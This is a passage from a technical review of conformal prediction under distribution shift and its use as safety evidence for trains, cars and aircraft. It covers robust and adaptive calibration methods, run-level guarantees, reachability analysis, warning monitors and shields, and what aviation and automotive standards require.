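*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) also protects against changes that have not been listed, as long as the new distribution is within a chosen distance of the old one. One of the distances it uses, the chi-squared divergence, is the average of ½(w−1)² over the calibration distribution, where w is the ratio of new to old probability. For the rise in night frames from 10% to 30%, the divergence is 0.22.

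Suppose a threshold has coverage β on data like the calibration data. The lowest coverage it can have under any distribution within distance ρ is

β − √(2ρβ(1−β))

The engineer finds the β for which this equals 90% and runs split conformal prediction with β as the target. The table gives the result for several changes in the share of night frames. The last column shows the result of the same calculation with total-variation distance, for which the worst case is β − d.

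| Night frames in service (10% in calibration) | Target needed, chi-squared | Extra interval width if errors follow a bell curve | Target needed, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 94.0% | 14% | 95% |
| 20% | 96.3% | 27% | unlimited sets |
| 30% | 98.4% | 46% | unlimited sets |
| 50% | 99.5% | 70% | unlimited sets |

These targets protect against every change of the same size, not only more night running. Total variation is the harsher measure because it covers cases where a fraction d of the data changes arbitrarily, including to errors larger than any seen before. Once d reaches α, no finite threshold is safe. The chi-squared distance excludes scores that were impossible in calibration, so its sets stay finite but offer no protection against a condition that produces entirely new errors.

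Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections. Recht and colleagues had built these test sets by closely following the original procedures. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. Recht and colleagues had not tried to make the images harder, so a railway that films the same lines again next year should not assume that its loss of coverage will be negligible. The robust method's prediction sets consistently had higher coverage and were not much larger.

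To choose the radius, Cauchois and colleagues searched the calibration data for regions with unusually large scores and made the radius big enough to cover them. They call the procedure a heuristic and say the most glaring open question is how much robustness is the right amount. Such a search can't allow for conditions that are absent from the calibration data, such as snow if none was recorded.

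Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, split the allowance into two parts that are easier to interpret. Every score may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the cases may change arbitrarily. The worst-case threshold is then

(the ordinary threshold for coverage 1 − α + ρ) + ε

In the distance example, suppose a new lens could add up to 1 metre to any error, and 3% of signals might be unfamiliar. The target rises to 93%, so the margin is based on the 19th error instead of the 18th. The 19th error is 14.0 metres, and adding 1 metre for the lens gives a margin of 15 metres, compared with 9.0 without these allowances. Unlike weighting, this method covers a change in the relation between image and answer.

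The engineer has to justify both numbers. Aolaritei and colleagues also show how to convert a limit on changes to the input into a limit on changes to the score, by multiplying ε by the most the score can change per unit change in the input. For a large neural network that factor may be enormous, so it is more practical to bound the errors directly, for instance by measuring them with several lenses.

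*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares split conformal prediction with robust methods on ImageNet photographs that were artificially corrupted with increasing severity. Split conformal prediction fell below its 90% coverage target at every severity level. The robust methods had higher coverage, and one with a calibration-conditional guarantee still gave usable prediction sets under mild to moderate corruption. All the methods degraded as severity grew. A fixed allowance for changed conditions eventually fails, and a larger allowance makes the prediction sets bigger even on clean images.

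Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to get smaller prediction sets. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) combines weighting with training that makes the model's scores more alike under the two conditions. On six datasets, this reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. A 3.2% gap is serious when the tolerated miss rate is 1%, and the method changes the model itself. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) adds that both this method and the worst-case one protect only marginal coverage, so a robust predictor can still miss most cases in fog.

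Observing a change in conditions as it happens can reduce the allowance a guarantee must make for it. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a vehicle's path among other moving agents and assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, drives the change. They use a generative model to produce calibration data for the current density, and a robust correction to allow for the difference between generated and real data. In a simulator, this method led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on the original conditions. The guarantee still requires a limit on how far the generated data are from real traffic, which is hard to establish for a density that nobody has recorded.

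### Following drift with feedback

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no assumption about the data, but they do need to learn the true answer after each prediction. Even after a change, they reason, there is usually some working miscoverage level that would produce the desired miss rate. Adaptive conformal inference searches for it with the rule

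α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the working level for prediction t, and γ is a step size. The error term err_t is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss and nine hits cancel out, so the level stays steady only when a tenth of the sets miss.

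The guarantee holds partly because the working level always stays between −γ and 1+γ. When the level falls below zero, the method outputs the set of all possible answers, which must contain the correct one, so the level rises again. When it goes above one, the method outputs an empty set, which must miss the correct answer, so the level falls.

Second, adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses)

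Rearranging this and using the limits on α_{T+1} gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ) / (γT)

With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 0.18 after 1,000 predictions and 0.018 after 10,000. The bound after 1,000 predictions looks almost worthless, because with a target miss rate of 10% it allows a miss rate of 28%.

The large figure comes from the harmless direction, in which the sets miss too rarely. Excess misses lower the working level, which can fall by only 0.105 before it reaches its lower limit. The average miss rate can therefore exceed the target by at most 0.105/(0.005T), which is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.2 after 10,000. The number of misses never exceeds a tenth of the predictions by more than 21, however the weather, the camera or the network changes.

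Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, calibrating on the latest 1,250 trading days and aiming for 90% coverage. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12, with coverage over two-year windows staying within the range expected if each prediction missed independently with 10% probability.

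In a second test, the task was to predict the 2020 presidential vote in about 3,000 American counties, with eastern counties reporting first. With a fixed level, coverage fell sharply at each change of time zone, while the adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over windows of 300 counties. An average over that many counties can hide a short run of misses.

The choice of score still affects how stable coverage is. In the stock test, coverage varied much more when Gibbs and Candès used the plain error as the score instead of dividing it by the predicted volatility.

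### What the online guarantee permits

Starting from a level of 0.1, the rule allows 23 misses in a row before the working level drops below zero and forces a hit. Longer runs are possible after an easy period. If a train meets 1,800 clear signals without a miss, the working level climbs to 1, and 223 consecutive misses can then follow in fog. The average over all 2,023 predictions would be 11%, well within the guarantee. The theorem does not exclude this case, though it is extreme, because the sets would have to keep containing the correct answer while they shrank almost to nothing.

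The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the prediction sets, so the program described earlier, which ignores the image and returns either every label or none, would meet the target. Adaptive conformal inference can behave in nearly the same way. Suppose a change makes every error larger than any in the calibration set. Every finite set then misses, and the working level falls below zero. The method outputs about nine unlimited sets, returns to a finite one, and misses again. The miss rate is 10%, but no informative set is correct. Adding recent errors to the calibration set, as Gibbs and Candès do in their test on stock data, eventually ends this cycle.

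Strict targets make the cycle worse. With α = 0.001, a starting level of 0.001 and the same step size, a single miss takes the working level to −0.004, and each hit raises it by only 0.000005, so the next 800 or so sets are unlimited. A smaller γ avoids this but allows more misses before the method adjusts.

The greatest obstacle for perception is that the method needs true answers. Gibbs and Candès left open what happens when answers arrive late or in batches. Their argument extends easily to a constant delay. If each answer arrives D predictions late, the allowance grows from 21 excess misses to 21 + D. A train that checks its estimates against a track map after every 50 signals could therefore have a meaningful guarantee over a year, although its threshold would stay fixed during any one journey. A car has no such map of pedestrians, and it can't use its own detector to supply the answers,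 because the detector's misses would then count as hits.

### Later online methods

Much of the later work concerns the step size, γ. A large γ lets the threshold adapt quickly but makes the sets fluctuate. Gibbs and Candès derive a second bound, on how far the miss rate at a single step deviates from the target in a simplified model of a changing environment. With γ = 0.005 and no drift, this bound still allows a typical deviation of about five percentage points, so a fixed threshold would be better if conditions were stable.

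In their follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several step sizes side by side and give more influence to those that have recently done well. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than ordinary coverage, because it holds only on average over the stream, and lists several other extensions. Zaffran and colleagues (2022) also combine step sizes. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) seek good performance over every stretch of time, short or long, by comparing the method's pinball loss in each stretch with that of the best fixed threshold. This measure penalises long runs of misses and also useless sets, such as those produced by alternating between unlimited and empty sets.

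Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) use ideas from control engineering. Their method adjusts the threshold directly, responds to the accumulated excess of misses, and can include a forecast of the next score. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) let the step size shrink over time. The long-run guarantee still holds for any sequence, and if the data are independent draws from one distribution, coverage at each step also approaches the target. However, the smaller steps make the method slower to react to a change that comes late.

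All these methods adjust to a change only after it has caused some prediction sets to miss the true value. Rahaman and colleagues prefer robust sets because a guarantee that holds on average over time does not ensure safety at any particular moment. When a train enters fog, the set for the first signal must be correct even though there has been no feedback yet on predictions made in the fog.

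## From a correct set to a safe system

A hazard analysis assesses the safety of a whole journey, but most of the guarantees described so far apply to one prediction at a time or to an average over many. Suppose a train's camera system produces one prediction set per frame, at ten frames a second, with 99% coverage. In one minute it produces 600 sets, and on average six of them do not contain the true value.

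The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities of all the frames. This limit is called the union bound, and the Bonferroni correction applies it to the four sides of a box. Here the sum is 600 × 1%, or 600%, which is uninformative because any probability is at most 100%.

The chance that a minute contains no miss depends on how the misses cluster. If they were independent, only 0.2% of minutes would contain none. If they came in streaks that each filled a whole minute, 99% of minutes would contain none, and in the other 1% every set would be wrong. Coverage per frame is 99% in both cases. The streaks are probably more dangerous, because a controller that combines several frames can ignore an isolated miss but not a minute of them.

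An engineer could lower the target miss rate per frame until the union bound, which adds up the rates for all frames, becomes useful. Using this bound to guarantee that 95% of minutes contain no miss requires a rate of one in 12,000 per frame. Calibrating for that rate takes at least 11,999 independent examples, and the same guarantee for ten-minute journeys takes about ten times as many.

### Scoring the whole run

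A better method treats each run (one complete trip or test drive) as a single calibration example and scores it by its largest error, as Brodeur and colleagues did with patients. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its error stays within the threshold for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α, however strongly the frames within a run are correlated.

A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 runs, or 59 if engineers want to make the claim with 95% confidence. Longer runs don't raise these minimums, though their largest errors tend to be larger. To claim that at most one journey in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, engineers need at least 9,999 runs.

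Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give an example of how such a bound becomes a guarantee about behaviour. A simulated robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places at set times, but has only noisy sensor readings of their locations. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and C is the calibrated bound on it. The planner chooses a path that passes within 0.6 − C of each sensed location. If neither reading is off by more than C, the robot passes within 0.6 of both true locations. With 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration examples, the sensor bound held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of 500 repetitions, against a target of 95%. If C were larger than 0.6, no path would satisfy the planner's condition.

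The sensor errors in this example don't depend on where the robot goes, so acting on the bound cannot invalidate it. For most vehicles, the errors do depend on location, because a camera's view changes as the vehicle moves.

### Verifying a vehicle with bounds that vary by place

Scoring a run by its largest error has the same drawback here as for radiation doses. If a racing car's sensors perform poorly at only one corner, the error there sets the margin for the whole track. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each region of the track its own bound.

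Reachability analysis uses these bounds on perception error to compute every state a vehicle could reach at each time step. It also needs a range of starting states, the equations of motion and the controller. If none of the reachable states touches a wall, the vehicle cannot hit one while the error stays within the bound. Nobody can write usable equations for everything a camera might see, so the analysis uses the calibrated bound in place of a model of the camera and its network. A loose bound is a problem because the uncertainty at one step widens the range of positions at the next.

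A run's score for a region is the largest error while the vehicle is in that region. The method splits the tolerated 5% of bad runs among the regions, so the union bound sums over a few regions instead of every time step. With seven equal shares, each region needs at least 139 runs. Splitting the 5% equally among 90 time steps would require at least 1,799, more than the 1,500 runs that Geng and colleagues used for calibration in their first test.

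The combined guarantee holds because the reachable sets allow for the worst errors within the limits. The vehicle can therefore leave these sets only if some error exceeds its limit. Such an error occurs in at most 5% of runs, so the vehicle stays inside the sets in at least 95%.

The table gives the results of the two simulated tests. The comparison method, by Cleaveland and colleagues, also scores whole runs but lets the bound vary with time instead of place.

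| | Car climbing a hill | Small racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | Blurred camera images | Laser scans |
| Length of a run | 90 steps | 50 steps |
| Runs for choosing regions, calibrating, testing | 500, 1,500, 2,000 | 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 |
| Test runs with every error within its bound (target 95%) | 94.7% to 96.1% | 96.6% to 97.7% |
| Smallest total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 2.456 m² |
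| Same, with bounds that vary by time | 5.51 | 2.469 m² |
| Computing time for the smallest sets | 256 hours | 213 hours |

Bounds that varied by location made the reachable sets 21% smaller for the hill-climbing car, but only 0.5% smaller for the racing car. The best analyses showed that the racing car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls in at least 95% of runs, compared with 20 centimetres for the other method. The analysis proves nothing about the remaining 5%, which may or may not be crashes. The result also depends on equations of motion that assume the tyres never slip.

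### Warnings with a limited rate of missed alarms

Some systems only warn a human driver. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calibrates such a system only on situations that turned out to be dangerous, which limits the share of dangerous situations it misses.

Suppose a program predicts how close another vehicle will come in the next few seconds. Engineers collect 39 situations in which a vehicle came dangerously close and sort the distances the program predicted for them. The system warns whenever a predicted distance is no greater than the 38th smallest of these. At most 2 in 40 dangerous situations, or 5%, then pass without a warning, by the ranking argument. This is Mondrian calibration with danger as the group, so the limit still holds if danger becomes more or less common in service.

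Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving from nuScenes and a larger Lyft dataset. They took one road user's path from each scene and defined danger by a distance in which vehicles straight ahead count as closer than those to the side. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the rate of missed alarms stayed within its limit on both datasets, and false alarms on nuScenes were well below 1% of safe situations. Because they split the data at random, the limit on missed alarms was expected to hold, so only the low rate of false alarms is informative.

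False alarms were more common in a robot gripper test with synthetic data. With a 5% limit on missed alarms, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised an alarm on 11% of successful ones. Relaxing the limit to 10% reduced false alarms to 4%. When random numbers replaced the network's score, the system still met its limit but raised false alarms in at least 90% of safe cases.

Strict limits need many dangerous examples, which are hard to collect. With T of them and a limit ε on missed alarms, Luo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate of any system that uses only the order of the scores is at least

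1 − (T+1)ε

With 50 examples and a limit of one missed alarm in 1,000, at least 94.9% of safe situations would trigger an alarm, even with a perfect predictor.

The limit is also an average, and misses may cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but more to a company with a large fleet. If a fleet meets 10,000 dangerous situations a year, a 5% limit allows an average of 500 missed alarms a year, and many of them could happen on the same foggy morning.

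The paper argues that clustering is not a serious concern in practice, because the missed-alarm rate varied little between random divisions of the Lyft data. But at a limit of 6%, the rate's variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, which is more than half the limit. More importantly, taking one path per scene and shuffling the scenes breaks up the clusters that would worry a fleet operator.

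### A monitor for test pilots

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly, so pilots need to know when to abort. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor for one such manoeuvre, in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity, and the monitor must raise its alarm at least 0.25 seconds before that happens.

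The monitor uses the last three sets of measurements to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then checks whether the prediction lies closer to states from unsafe flights or to states from safe ones. Calibration on 50 unsafe simulated flights sets how close to the unsafe states a prediction must be to trigger an alarm. Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten different sets and tested each on 500 simulated flights. The average rate of missed alarms stayed below target across the range of targets they tried. A simpler monitor that set a threshold on the predicted sideways acceleration raised no more false alarms than this one, but it works only when engineers can write the safety limit as a formula.

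Each simulated flight uses an aircraft with randomly chosen properties, and the guarantee treats the real aircraft as another random choice from the same range. A test programme has one aircraft, so the stated probability partly reflects the engineers' uncertainty about it. If its true properties make the alarm late, the alarm may be late on every flight. The simulation also leaves out the pilot's reaction. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to respond to a simple signal, which leaves little time for the aircraft to respond.

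### Shields, and sets that permit no action

A shield is a program that sits between a controller and a vehicle and blocks actions that are too risky. Engineers usually design shields assuming that the vehicle's exact position is known. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead give the shield a prediction set of possible states. The shield allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. If the set contains the true state, every allowed action is acceptable in that state.

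Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They simulated it with a small wheeled robot and defined 15 states by combining five sideways positions with three headings. They used 825 of the 5,500 simulated images (15%) for calibration. For each state and action, software computed the lowest achievable probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within the next five steps. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a limit, set at 10%, 20% or 30%.

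Scarbro and colleagues then computed what would happen over journeys of up to 30 steps with coverage targets of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage made failures less likely, but it also made the sets larger, so the shield more often had no action left to allow, which they call being stuck. They plot the probability of this without listing values, but describe the robot as very likely to get stuck at the two higher targets. At those targets, it completed fewer journeys than with an ordinary shield, which trusted the network's single best guess and never got stuck. At 95%, it got stuck less often than at the higher targets and completed more journeys than with the ordinary shield.

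Failures fall partly because the calculation ends a robot's journey when it gets stuck, so no later failure can be counted. The study does not cover what a real vehicle should do at that point, though Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, going straight on, halting or calling a human operator. Halting is usually safe for a train but not for an aircraft on final approach.

Even a train cannot stop very often. If one frame in 1,000 produces a set that permits no action, a system that handles ten frames a second will have no permitted action 36 times an hour. Taking another image helps only if it produces a smaller set, and consecutive frames usually look much alike. The engineers could make the train brake only when the problem persists for, say, five frames. That rule has its own error rate, which per-frame coverage does not determine, so they would have to calibrate or test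 it on whole approaches to a signal.

Limiting the risk of each action also says little about a journey. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if perception is perfect and the robot never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1−λ)ⁿ

where λ is the limit for each action. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, this allows a failure probability of 96%. The actual probability may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show it, and they leave a version for imperfect perception to future work. Their calculation for imperfect perception also draws a new prediction set at each step that depends only on the robot's current state. A patch of glare that misleads the network for several frames in a row therefore has no place in it.

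### When the controller changes its own data

Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images taken from random positions on the taxiway. A robot with a working shield spends its time in other places, so its images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that the intended guarantee for each action does not follow.

This is the same feedback loop as for a train that brakes according to its prediction sets. Scarbro and colleagues suggest deliberately repeating this loop by calibrating, running the shielded robot, collecting new images and calibrating again. They have not tried it, and nobody knows yet whether the process settles, because each new threshold changes the robot's behaviour again.

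Another option for this robot would be to calibrate separately for each of the 15 states. It would then not matter how often the shield sends the robot to each state, as long as the images from each state still look like the ones used to calibrate it. If the 825 calibration images are spread evenly, each state has 55, which is enough for 95% coverage but not for 99%.

Geng and colleagues avoid the loop by keeping the controller fixed. They record the calibration runs with the same controller they verify, and they use the bounds in the analysis, not in the vehicle. Any later change to the controller would require new calibration runs.

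*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the calibrated bound to decide when a vehicle's main controller should hand over to a more cautious backup. A learned model predicts the safety margin the backup could maintain from the next state. The system subtracts a calibrated allowance for the model's error and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. The calibration states, one from each of 10,000 runs, came from a version of the system that switched without the allowance. Adding the allowance makes the backup take over earlier, so the vehicle visits different states.

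Tabbara and colleagues simulated a car overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic and ran 50 trials of each version. The main controller alone hit another vehicle or left the road in 46% of trials. With each of five separately trained models, the rate was between 2% and 22%, and with all five combined it was 4%. Larger allowances did not steadily reduce violations, although they should make the car more cautious. Tabbara and colleagues suggest this may be because 50 trials are few, and because the backup had learned from situations close to danger and so could behave unpredictably when it took over far from danger.

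The model with the largest allowance also had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute the violations to its excessive caution, but the comparison cannot establish this. A model gets a large allowance because it often overestimates safety, so this one may have had the most violations because it was the worst of the five.

Their remedy is to freeze the finished system, run it again from new random starting points and count the runs that fail. If the starting points and surroundings are representative, the system behaves in these runs as it will in service. They derive their guarantee from conformal prediction, in the form that Coppola and Mazo dispute, but the Clopper–Pearson limit applies directly. Two failed runs in 50 give an upper limit of about 12% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. The prediction sets help engineers design the controller, but this test does not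 use their coverage, so the evidence of safety comes from the count of failed runs.

Warning systems also become harder to recalibrate once people respond to them. Luo and colleagues define a dangerous situation as one that would become unsafe without a warning. If the system warns and the driver brakes, nobody can tell whether the situation would have become unsafe. Records from service therefore lack many of the dangerous examples needed for recalibration, starting with the most obvious ones. Drivers may also pay less attention once they rely on the alarm. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of warnings on behaviour to later research.

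### From simulation to hardware

All of these results come from simulated or synthetic data, except those from recorded driving, in which no driver heard a warning. Calibration on simulated runs gives a guarantee for further simulated runs. Extending that guarantee to a real vehicle requires a limit on how far real runs differ from simulated ones, and finding that limit requires real runs.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) covers two simulated systems and one physical vehicle, a small camera-driven racing car. A program uses the car's camera images to predict the probability that the car will still be on the track a given number of frames later. The program does not steer, so its predictions cannot change the data. Each calibration example comes from a separate run.

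Mao and colleagues bound the error in the predicted probability by grouping similar predictions and drawing many random samples, with replacement, from each group. For every sample, they compare the average prediction with the share of cases that stayed safe, and they take a high percentile of the differences as the bound. All the samples reuse the same recorded runs, so the guarantee is relative to that fixed set of records, as they note. A bound for the car's next drive would also have to allow for the limited number of runs in each group.

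## What standards, regulators and safety-case proposals say

Regulators and standards committees mostly ask for performance limits with a stated confidence and let the applicant choose the method. An applicant who wants credit for a conformal guarantee therefore has to show which requirement it meets. Aviation has the most explicit requirements of this kind.

### EASA and generalisation bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, lists numbered objectives and describes the evidence EASA expects to accept for them. The paper is not law, but EASA can apply it to a specific aircraft project through a document called a Certification Review Item.

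Objective LM-04 comes closest to a conformal guarantee. The applicant must provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error measured in development and the error in service. The agency writes such a bound as

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

where the probability refers to the training sets that the developer might have drawn. Calibration-conditional coverage has the same two levels, a limit on the error and a confidence in that limit, but there the probability refers to calibration sets.

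In its guidance on LM-04, EASA names statistical learning theory and does not name conformal prediction. The example it gives uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With N training examples, the bound is

gap < √((d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

If d is one million, which is modest for an image detector, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with 100 million training images. The agency accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to bounds they can compute from a large test set, regardless of the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard inequality limits the gap to 1.2 percentage points at the same confidence.

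An applicant could present a conformal guarantee as a bound of this second kind by counting an error whenever the prediction set does not contain the true answer. The bound would then apply to the sets and not to the network's single best answer, so the rest of the system would have to use the sets. The applicant would also need an extra data set, because images used to set the threshold cannot also serve as an independent test of it. EASA expects the test set for a safety-related application to share no data with the training and validation sets, and under objective LM-14 the applicant must use the test set to verify the bounds.

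Other objectives require evidence that overall coverage does not provide. Under LM-13, for example, the applicant must test the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and on inputs from outside its intended domain. Calibrating separately for fog would help with the adverse conditions but not with the out-of-domain inputs.

For now, EASA also rules out online learning, which it describes as "continual or adaptive learning". This is a problem for adaptive conformal inference, which changes its threshold after each observation according to whether the prediction set contained the true value. Even if the network's weights stayed frozen, the component's outputs would come to depend on data that no assessor had seen. Recalibrating on the ground and submitting the new threshold as a new version would be easier to defend.

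### What the agency's research project and later drafts add

EASA commissioned a research project called MLEAP to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. It asked for methods and tools to guarantee generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues published the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The report expresses the contractors' views, not EASA's.

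They classify the known generalisation bounds and warn that developers misunderstand them. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights get worse as generalisation improves. Their findings on data matter more for conformal prediction, because exchangeability requires the calibration data to represent the data seen in service. They identify more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods helped structure an assessment but still required expert analysis. A safety case therefore cannot yet cite a standard tool that establishes exchangeability for images.

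Two newer EASA documents are still drafts. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They respond to the European Union's AI Act and set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the notice closed in March 2026, the agency had not yet answered them in September, and a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

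EASA's announcements of the two drafts do not mention conformal prediction, but a short announcement would rarely name a single statistical method, so this reveals little about the full texts. EASA's priorities are clearer in a paper it prepared for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). The paper suggests that these authorities ask applicants how representative their data are and how they will detect drift after deployment. Conformal prediction does not answer either question, although its guarantee depends on good answers to both.

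### The joint aviation standard and the American approach

The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing a common standard for learned components in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December instead of the previous target of June.

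Aviation ranks components by the harm their failure could cause: level A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major) or D (minor). According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only levels C and D, and only supervised models that do not change in service. The committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and accepted errors, though the slides do not mention conformal prediction.

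The committee also states that a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This looks hard to reconcile with an accepted error rate, since a predictor calibrated to miss 1% of the time gives some wrong answers even when it works as designed. One way to reconcile them is to write the miss rate into the requirement. Software engineers can then verify that the onboard program applies the approved threshold correctly, and statisticians can verify that the threshold gives the required coverage.

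American regulators have started with individual projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one of the first, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The component was at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on what evidence the company would provide about the network's design, training data and test results.

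Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on the development process and wants more evaluation of the finished model. The agency expects applicants to define requirements for several characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include "expected error" and a "level of confidence", a quantitative statistical assessment of the quality of the model's output. A calibrated interval seems well suited to both, because it describes the finished predictor and gives a number for each. The list also includes data completeness, which the applicant would have to establish separately.

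Britain's Military Aviation Authority comes closest to asking for a two-level guarantee. Its *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) requires developers to define performance targets for AI components in their operating context, and to demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. Demonstrating a miss rate of at most 1% requires at least 299 independent examples at 95% confidence and 688 at 99.9%, so raising the confidence requires far less extra data than demonstrating a much lower miss rate.

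Other official work recommends better treatment of uncertainty but does not settle on a method. The safety assessment chapter of Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II*, an earlier study of neural networks for aircraft, has a section on estimating and validating uncertainty. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, concludes that engineers need new AI-specific standards and better methods for managing uncertainty in models.

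### Cars and the project-specific argument

The car industry divides the problem among several standards, according to a presentation by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy. ISO 26262 covers whether engineers have implemented a function correctly. ISO 21448 covers whether the function is safe enough even when nothing is broken, for example when a working camera cannot see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

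The consultancy quotes the ISO/PAS 8800 drafters as saying that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk with AI. The drafters instead offer principles for a project-specific assurance argument. So even if a list of techniques included conformal prediction, a developer would still have to explain why a coverage figure supports a particular safety claim, and the assessor would have to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

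### Proposals to use conformal guarantees as evidence

French researchers have made the most concrete proposals for trains and aircraft. Mendil and colleagues, who wrote a software library, and Andéol and colleagues, who published railway studies, both propose using conformal prediction as one part of the evidence for certification.

Zouzou and colleagues, who tested enlarged boxes around runways, describe a more ambitious goal in their presentation, an autonomous system that ensures a safe landing. If each of the system's three stages had a calibrated miss rate of 1%, the union bound would guarantee a miss rate of at most 3% for the whole chain. The first issue of the joint aviation standard will not cover such a system if a failure could destroy the aircraft. A version that only advises the pilot is more likely to fit within level C or D.

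*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to give quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems in general. It requires a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world. A conformal bound on sensor error could supply part of the world model. Geng and colleagues' analysis of the racing car has this structure, with the track walls as the specification and reachability analysis as the verifier. Their result also assumes that the tyres never slip, an assumption that calibrating the sensors cannot support.

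Supporters have a good case for conformal prediction even if 99% seems low. Authorities are asking for numerical bounds on large networks, and the bounds from classical learning theory are too loose to use. Conformal prediction gives a usable figure for a trained network, with a proof that an assessor can check. Bellotti and Zhao call the method extremely beneficial for trustworthy AI. It also lets the system act on the uncertainty in each prediction. A held-out test can show that a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, but a train can respond to a prediction set of "red or yellow" by slowing down at that particular signal.

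A sceptic who accepts the theorems can still object that the figure depends on exchangeability, which is least certain in the conditions that worry a hazard analyst. The assessor will want an independent test anyway, and can use it to compute a limit on the miss rate without conformal theory. Presenting a theorem with the figure might even do harm, if it leads readers to trust a claim about fog more than the few foggy images behind it justify.

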